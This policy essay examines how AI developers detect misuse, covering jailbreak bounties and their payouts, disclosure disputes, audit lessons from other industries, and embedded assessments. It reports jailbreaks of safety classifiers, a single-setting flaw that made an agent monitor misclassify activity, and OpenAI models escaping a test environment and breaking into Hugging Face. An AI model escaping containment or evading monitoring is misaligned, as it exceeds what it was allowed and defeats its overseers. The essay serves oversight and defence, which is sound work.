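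In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. Four participants then got past them on all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000, including two prizes it had not promised.

Anthropic's challenge paid participants an hourly rate that few specialists would accept in a contract. Anthropic estimated that the 339 participants it counted as serious, who had each passed at least one question, spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, which works out to about $15 an hour. Everyone who tried spent more than 10,000 hours in total, which lowers the rate to less than $5.50 an hour.

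A more recent bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan, tested the hacking safeguards for Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives the results up to June 5:

| | Public part | Private part |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Fable 5 |
| Entries | About 100,000 attempts | 2,000 submissions |
| Jailbreaks for a single task | 2 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 0 |

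These numbers are less reassuring than they look. Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 public attempts took around 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each. A determined attacker might also be able to automate attacks through the API and return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them, neither of which participants could do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more success against the final safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to individual hacking questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a complete one. The bounty set longer tasks than single questions, so the results are consistent, but a few specialists had found a weakness that the bounty's results did not reveal.

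OpenAI's announcements of its biology bounties do not include results, and its NDA prevents participants from publishing theirs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the safeguards withstood attempts by hundreds of experts or were hardly tested.

### Payment for each finding

A bounty is cheap for the developer because it pays only participants who find a weakness. This works well while weaknesses are fairly easy to find, but as the safeguards improve, skilled people have less reason to try.

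Suppose an expert could earn $150 an hour elsewhere and expects to spend 100 hours on a bounty. That time is worth $15,000, so a $50,000 reward is worth pursuing only if the chance of winning it is above 30%. If better safeguards reduced the chance to 5%, the reward would have to be $300,000. Some people would still take part for the challenge or the reputation, but an NDA makes it harder to build a reputation.

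Anthropic ran into this problem with the Gray Swan bounty. It continued the private part as hourly paid work because the task was so difficult and it wanted to keep participants engaged. Under hourly pay, the developer also pays for failed attempts, as it would under a fixed-fee contract with a supplier such as Alice.

Developers also compete with other buyers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that, without well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious researcher might sell it on the black market. OpenAI pays much more for some security flaws, up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That sum is only for exceptional critical findings, but it shows that OpenAI could afford to pay more for a jailbreak that helped people make biological weapons.

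Paying per finding requires a clear test of what counts, and a fixed list of forbidden questions provides one. Fraud and influence campaigns are harder to test for. The fake dating-app personas, for example, relied on conversations that looked like ordinary role-play, so a bounty participant would have had no forbidden answer to submit as proof.

A clear test can also exclude real dangers. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts attacks that hijack someone else's agent only if they work at least half the time. An attack that worked one time in ten would not qualify, even though a criminal who tried it on 1,000 people would hijack about 100 agents. OpenAI needs some threshold, or its staff would have to investigate every accident that a participant could not repeat. But it could accept a lower success rate for attacks that are easy to repeat at scale.

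Someone has to examine the reports, even if none earns a reward. At 15 minutes each, the 2,000 private submissions would have taken 500 hours of specialists' time. Language models add to this work because anyone can use one to write a plausible report about a weakness that does not exist. Anthropic's security bounty requires a working demonstration and lets staff close unverified AI-written reports. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, which discourages copying but also rewards speed over thorough investigation.

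Automated grading can save time. In the 2025 challenge, Anthropic had Claude compare participants' answers with those of a model without safeguards. The grader refused to score about 1% of submissions. This was apparently a minor problem, since Anthropic found that running the grader again would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions. A developer would still want a person to check any result that could earn $50,000.

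### Who decides what counts

The developer usually writes the test, judges the entries and pays the reward, so it has reasons to reject valid reports. Rejecting one saves money, but protecting its reputation is probably the stronger motive. For example, a developer that has just called its safeguards the strongest yet would not want to announce a universal jailbreak soon after.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 shows how much can depend on the definition of a break. Trajectory Labs, a contracted testing company, reported 11 candidate breaks of the hacking safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one contained only work its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had obtained material acceptable on its own. Six of those sessions produced no working attack, and four produced one only with help from a less capable model.

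Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable if the question is whether Fable 5.1 knowingly helped with an attack. But real attackers also combine models, so a developer should want to know about the four sessions that ended in a working attack. Trajectory Labs was working under contract. If it had instead been taking part in a bounty that rewarded only jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 by itself, it might have earned nothing for the same findings and would have had little reason to report them.

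Finding a weakness in a safeguard can have much larger consequences than a reward. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also produced more false positives. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

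Anthropic badly wanted its model back on sale, so it was not a neutral judge of the report. But it named the other models it had tested, which gives outsiders something to check. It also started drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The draft scale runs from 0 to 4. Anthropic bases the score on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero regardless of the other factors. A developer may raise the calculated score but may not lower it.

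This would make grading more consistent, and the rule against lowering scores is useful, but the developer still chooses the numbers that go into the calculation. Because the score compares a jailbreak with existing tools, it can also fall when other companies release stronger models, even if the jailbreak works as well as before. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would be a poor basis for rewards, because participants could lose money over a competitor's release.

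### The dispute over reporting jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that many people who find a jailbreak have no usable way to report it. They say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either have no disclosure programme or exclude jailbreaks from it. SpaceXAI offers an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

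Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it. They also dispute that fixes take so long, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's quick retraining experiment partly supports their view, although it used thousands of prompts and increased false positives.

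The claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to send a weapons-related jailbreak is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's security policy gives an email address for jailbreaks, and in May 2025 the company also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums. But the policy's legal protection is for security research, so someone who emails a jailbreak cannot be sure that it covers them.

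Researchers accepted into a bounty have to sign an NDA, which may prevent someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models from warning the other companies. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some people in an online discussion of OpenAI's biology bounty also objected to the NDA. A few comments do not show how many experts stayed away, but OpenAI might have wanted the people who objected to take part.

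A good argument for secrecy is that one developer's fix does not protect another developer's model, so publishing a biological jailbreak after the first fix could still help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay secret, but they want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period, and to warn governments and other affected developers. They also want developers to publish their grading rules, allow appeals to an independent expert and accept reports all year.

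Developers could adopt these changes without waiting for each other. Anthropic's programme for hacking with Fable 5 already has several of them, and it began about a month before the two researchers published their criticism. They suspect that Anthropic opened it because of government pressure over Fable 5, and point out that Anthropic's weapons bounty is still much more secretive. The greater danger of biological information may justify some of the extra secrecy, but not keeping even a general description of a fixed weakness secret indefinitely.

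Their larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard and warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. Developers would fund the rewards and have a limited time to fix each problem before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks it had received and how long each developer took to fix them. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

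A clearinghouse would stop developers from suppressing reports, and researchers would not need a contact at each company. But it would hold working jailbreaks for many models at once, making it an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. It could reduce the danger by deleting full prompts once every affected developer had confirmed a fix. It would also depend on developers' cooperation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that a developer may prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a record that it knew about a weakness could help someone sue it later.

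### Paying people to report malicious users

Developers that pay for reports of weaknesses could also pay people to identify those who exploit them. Outsiders do sometimes find malicious users, as Gambit did in the Mexican case. But an accusation is much harder to verify than a jailbreak. A developer can test a reported jailbreak by running it, regardless of who sent it or why. To check an accusation, the developer may have to read the accused person's conversations.

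A reward for reporting misuse would let strangers get a developer to read someone's private conversations. People might accuse a business rival or a former partner, or search a colleague's computer for suspicious prompts. Even an honest accuser could mistake a novelist or a penetration tester for a criminal.

People could also stage the misuse. Suppose a developer pays $1,000 for each malicious account reported, and a cheat spends $50 to open an account and request malware, then has an accomplice report it. If the developer recognises nine in ten staged cases and pays nothing for them, the cheat still earns an average of $100 per case, a profit of $50. The developer would have to recognise more than 95% of staged cases to make the scheme unprofitable.

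Some evidence suggests that criminals would try to collect such bounties. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who claimed to have received HackerOne bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic does not say whether it confirmed the payments. The attacker also appeared to gather bounty reports to learn about the weaknesses of particular targets.

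If the claim is true, the two companies paid a criminal but may have learned about real flaws that they could fix. A developer that paid for a staged case of misuse would only get to ban an account created for the purpose. The attacker's interest in old reports is also a reason to keep technical details out of published jailbreak reports, and the payments show why developers should check the identities of bounty participants. Identity checks would not stop someone with a clean record from collecting a reward and selling the same jailbreak before the developer fixed it.

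Rewards could work for evidence that a developer can verify without reading anyone's conversations. A leaked API key is the best example. The developer can confirm that the key is real, cancel it and warn the customer. Someone could still leak a key deliberately and have a friend report it, so the developer should keep the reward small and pay only once for keys from the same account.

Tips about influence campaigns or weapons work need more judgement. Developers could give research organisations a fixed grant to investigate these tips, regardless of how many people the organisations accused. The groups that investigated the Central African radio station had spent years learning about the Wagner Group, and a reward for each account would have paid them for only a small part of that work.

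## How paid auditors and security suppliers have behaved in other industries

AI developers have bought help with misuse detection for only a few years, and people outside these companies know little about how well the suppliers do the work. Other industries have a much longer history of paying outside firms to look for problems. Pollution audits, credit ratings, retail security and content moderation each resemble some part of misuse detection.

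### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Normally, the factory chose and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and send the results to the board.

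The system had formal safeguards. The board recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial. At that price, many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

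In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
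| Payment | The factory pays a price it has negotiated | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some factories audited under the usual system. Auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they had reported 73% of factories as just below the limit, where a reading attracts little attention. In the repeat readings, only 19% of factories were just below the limit and 59% were above it.

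Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The factories also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, whose affiliates ran the trial, reports a 28% reduction. Most of it came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports probably reduced pollution most where the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

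Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This suggests that the terms of a contract can matter more to an AI developer than the supplier's reputation.

The trial cannot show which of the new terms mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the terms depend on each other. An auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody checked its work, and an auditor whose work was checked could still profit from a reputation for leniency if factories chose their auditors. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

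Repeat checks are the easiest part for a developer to copy. If the developer's own staff re-examine a random 20% of an outside reviewer's decisions, a reviewer who carelessly clears ten malicious accounts has a

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

chance that at least one of them will come up again.

A second pollution measurement comes close to the true value, but a second reviewer may misread a conversation in the same way as the first. Repeat checks also miss malicious accounts that no classifier flagged.

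The factories wanted a clean report, so the trial is closer to work a client intends to publish, such as Alice's comparison of Amazon's model with its competitors, than to private advice.

Gujarat later extended the reform to the whole state. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the trial, the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors. J-PAL reports that the factory still pays, but the fee is fixed. A company can pay for its own audit without having much influence over the result, as long as it doesn't choose the auditor or set the price.

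Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and far fewer organisations are qualified to examine a frontier developer.

### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on these ratings, but the company or bank that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency. An agency that rates harshly may lose the issuer's future business to a competitor.

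Before 2008, the rating agencies gave their highest rating, AAA, to thousands of securities backed by American mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. These ratings were plainly too high, but that alone doesn't show the fees were to blame. House prices fell much further than most forecasters expected, and an agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake.

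Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the effect of the fees. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by a pool of debts. At one agency, an internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented team whose ratings the agency sold, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

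Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. One would not expect honest forecasting errors to vary with the agency's commercial interests.

Defenders of the system argue that agencies have a reputation to protect. A rating is worth buying only if investors believe it, so an agency that sells flattering ratings will eventually lose its business. This is partly true. Duflo and colleagues accept that large agencies in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, and they found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

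Three agencies dominated the credit ratings market before 2008, but their reputations did not keep their mortgage ratings reliable. The agencies were paid immediately, years before their errors came to light. A few investment banks also brought them much of their mortgage ratings business, so an agency that offended one bank could lose many future deals.

Suppliers to frontier AI developers also depend on a few large clients. Their mistakes may be even harder to notice than those of rating agencies, because the public learns when a borrower defaults but not when a malicious user goes undetected. In the earlier hypothetical example, honesty was more profitable for a supplier with eight clients because a scandal would have driven them all away. The history of credit ratings is a reason to doubt that suppliers will give a distant scandal that much weight when next year's contract is at stake.

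As with the Gujarat auditors, the comparison is weaker when a supplier advises the developer privately. A developer that uses the findings itself is more like an investor who pays for a rating, because it is harmed if they are wrong.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. An AI developer could easily copy this reform by paying a supplier's full fee before seeing the findings. The developer could then no longer threaten to withhold payment, though it could still threaten to hire someone else next time.

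### The Target breach

In late 2013, attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers from Target, a large American retailer. The US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses. The committee's staff did no forensic work of their own, so some details are uncertain.

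| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | Target receives certification under the card industry's security standard |
| November 12 | Attackers first enter Target's network |
| Around November 28 | Symantec's antivirus software detects malicious activity |
| November 30 | Attackers install software for sending out stolen data, and FireEye's detection system raises urgent alerts |
| December 2 | Attackers begin sending the data out, and FireEye's system raises more alerts |
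| December 12 | The US Justice Department contacts Target about the breach |
| December 15 | Target removes most of the malicious software |

The outside suppliers' tools worked. FireEye's first alerts came two days before any data left the network and were about the software that the attackers used to remove it. Target's security team did not respond, and it had not allowed FireEye's system to delete malicious software automatically. Target learned of the breach from the government almost two weeks later.

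The alerts had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought employees might have dismissed them as false positives if the system raised alarms often. Some of Target's security staff had also raised concerns about weaknesses in the payment system before the attack. It is unclear whether the company acted on those concerns.

Misuse detection could fail in almost the same way. In the earlier invented example, only one flag in eleven was correct, and a developer that bought a second detection tool would give its reviewers more flags to clear. The second tool would help only if someone had the time to examine the new flags and the authority to act on them. A contract could require the supplier to call a named manager about any serious alert that nobody has answered within a few hours.

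Target's own staff ignored the alerts, so the breach is not evidence that Target should have done the detection itself. Gujarat's pollution board had a similar problem. Factories complained that it never used the audit reports, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016), and in 2010 the state's High Court ordered the board to act on them instead of letting them "collect dust in the archives".

Before Target was breached, an outside assessor had found that the part of its network handling card data met the industry's standard. The attackers reportedly got in with a password stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that used Target's network for billing and project management. The standard required a second login step for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was not technically part of the payment system. A former Target manager said the company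 rarely required the extra step from minor contractors.

The assessor may have applied the standard correctly and still missed the way in. An auditor of misuse detection could make the same mistake by testing only a developer's newest model. The attacker in Gambit's retail case used an older model, and an excellent result for the newest one would not have shown whether the developer could detect misuse of the older one.

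### Outsourced content moderation

Social media companies have far more experience with outsourced review than AI developers do. Some suppliers work in both industries, including Accenture and TaskUs, which moderate content for OpenAI.

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), by Paul Barrett of New York University, reports that about 15,000 people reviewed content for Facebook, most of them employed by outside suppliers. Users and automated systems flagged some 3 million items a day. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had acknowledged that reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. At that rate, Facebook would have made about 300,000 mistakes a day.

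Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (The Verge, 2019) describes conditions at a Phoenix site that the outsourcing company Cognizant ran for Facebook. Moderators earned $28,800 a year, while Facebook's median employee earned $240,000. Several described panic attacks and lasting distress from watching violent videos. Hiring moderators through suppliers did not protect Facebook from a lawsuit over alleged harm to their mental health, which it agreed to settle for $52 million in 2020.

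Cognizant announced in 2019 that it would stop moderating content. A developer that relied on one supplier for its reviewers could lose them in the same way, along with what they had learned about the developer's rules.

Newton reports that Facebook checked the quality of the work by selecting 50 or 60 of each moderator's roughly 1,500 weekly decisions for review. The target was 95% accuracy, but the Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s.

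A sample of that size is too small to judge one person each week. If a moderator is right exactly 95% of the time and the auditor checks 55 decisions, three mistakes are enough to miss the target, and the chance of at least three is about 52%. A moderator who met the standard would therefore appear to fail it about every other week. Scores for a whole site are much more reliable because they combine thousands of decisions. A developer should use such checks mainly to judge the supplier, and look at several months of results before judging an individual.

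The figures from Phoenix do not establish that outsourcing caused the mistakes, because they do not compare in-house and outsourced reviewers given the same content and the same time. Someone who makes 1,500 decisions in a 40-hour week has 96 seconds for each, and Facebook's own employees would also make many errors at that speed.

Social media companies valued moderation suppliers for the same flexibility and language coverage that attract AI developers. Barrett nevertheless argued that the companies should bring moderation in-house and double the number of moderators. He thought outsourcing had let them treat a central part of their business as marginal, and that direct employment would give moderators better pay, more support and closer contact with the people who write the rules.

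The argument for in-house review is stronger for misuse detection than for social media moderation, because conversations with an AI model are usually private, while most posts on a social network already have an audience. Misuse reviewers also need more context than a single item provides. There could also be much less work. The hypothetical developer with 10 million accounts needed about a dozen reviewers for one classifier, and it could easily employ them itself. A developer with a billion users and many classifiers would need far more reviewers, which would make a supplier more attractive.

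### Independent audits of in-house detection

A developer could also keep detection in-house and let independent auditors test it. An auditor can learn a good deal from a sample of conversations, while outside reviewers have to read every conversation assigned to them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of a developer's whole organisation instead of a single model. The audits would check the developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover four kinds of risk, including intentional misuse.

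The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The last column of this table shows how they apply to misuse detection.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to models through an API, the ability to switch classifiers off, and some internal information | Whether the classifiers block a set of known attacks |
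| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with incident histories, decision records and interviews across departments | Whether staff followed their own procedures in a sample of cases |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine any area of concern | How much misuse the developer misses, using cases the auditor selects |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with a full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | Whether the developer is hiding cases or running models without monitoring |

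Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider the two highest levels, the only ones meant to address deliberate deception, not yet feasible.

An AAL-1 audit could easily miss a failure like Target's, because the classifiers might flag every test attack while the staff ignored the flags. To discover this, the auditor would have to check how staff handled the flags, which requires the records and interviews of an AAL-2 audit.

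In a hypothetical example, reviewers dismissed 9,000 flags last month, and an auditor rereads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. If 1% of the dismissals had been wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 would have been about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). After rereading one in thirty of the conversations, the auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the reviewers wrongly dismissed fewer than 90 flags.

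This sample would not include misuse that nobody flagged. To test how well the developer detects such misuse, the auditor could open 50 accounts and use them to imitate fraud or hacking. If the developer caught 30, its estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The estimate would be too high if real attackers were more careful than the auditor. Even so, it would provide a figure missing from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published reports.

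Audits of this kind go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change the risk of misuse by relaxing a filter's threshold or replacing a classifier. They want audit findings to lapse automatically when such changes undermine them. An audit of Fable 5 from early June 2026, for example, would not have covered the classifier that Anthropic trained later that month.

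The paper also addresses the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits. It calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. It proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms. Such a body could repeat some of the auditors' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

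Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), is more cautious. In its report on third-party assessments, it accepts that outsiders can help to confirm claims about safeguards, but only "where appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of discretion.

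### Embedded assessments

An auditor who works in the developer's offices can follow up on surprises more easily than one who receives selected documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper led by GovAI, proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Other industries already have such arrangements. Each American nuclear plant, for example, has at least two resident government inspectors.

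METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have struggled to find this flaw. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix another of the problems METR found.

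The second assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the models' behaviour. They could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI also had broad rights to remove nonpublic information from their report.

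Both assessments concerned the behaviour of AI agents inside the company, and so does most of the proposal. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine at least how internal agents are monitored and restricted, and whether models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. Their list of further uses omits detecting misuse by customers, though they say the list is incomplete.

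Embedded evaluators would suit misuse detection well. A flaw like the one METR found could leave some customers' requests unmonitored, and an outside tester might never notice. An embedded evaluator could follow a flag from the first alert to the final decision and measure how long malicious users kept their accounts. When an outside firm reported an attack, as Gambit did in Mexico, the evaluator could check whether the developer had already flagged the attacker. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, the evaluator could interview employees who had disagreed with the decision not to call the police.

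The evaluator would have to read some private conversations, so the privacy objection to outside reviewers also applies here, on a smaller scale. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, activity logs and limits on what evaluators can take away as precautions. An evaluator also could not examine conversations the developer never kept, such as those stored only by business customers.

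Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing. For misuse detection, the evaluator could publish the share of test accounts that the developer caught, but not how it caught them. Serious problems would go to a senior employee responsible for safety and, if unresolved, to the board. A procedure like this might have taken the warnings at Target past the team that was ignoring them.

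Developers may worry that a candid report will end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Because embedded assessments are voluntary, a developer that hosts one takes on a legal risk that its competitors can avoid.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, but a developer can still influence who those evaluators are. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties with the developer. They also discuss rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. Gujarat also had a rotation rule, but its auditors still filed false reports while the factories chose and paid them.

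Mandatory audits could have the same weakness. Charnock and colleagues note that a 2026 Illinois law requires large frontier developers to "retain" a third party each year to audit their compliance. If each developer can pick its auditor and negotiate the fee, Illinois will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Assigning evaluators at random would achieve little at first because so few are qualified. But developers could pay into a common fund whose managers set the fees, hired the evaluators and decided whose contracts to renew.
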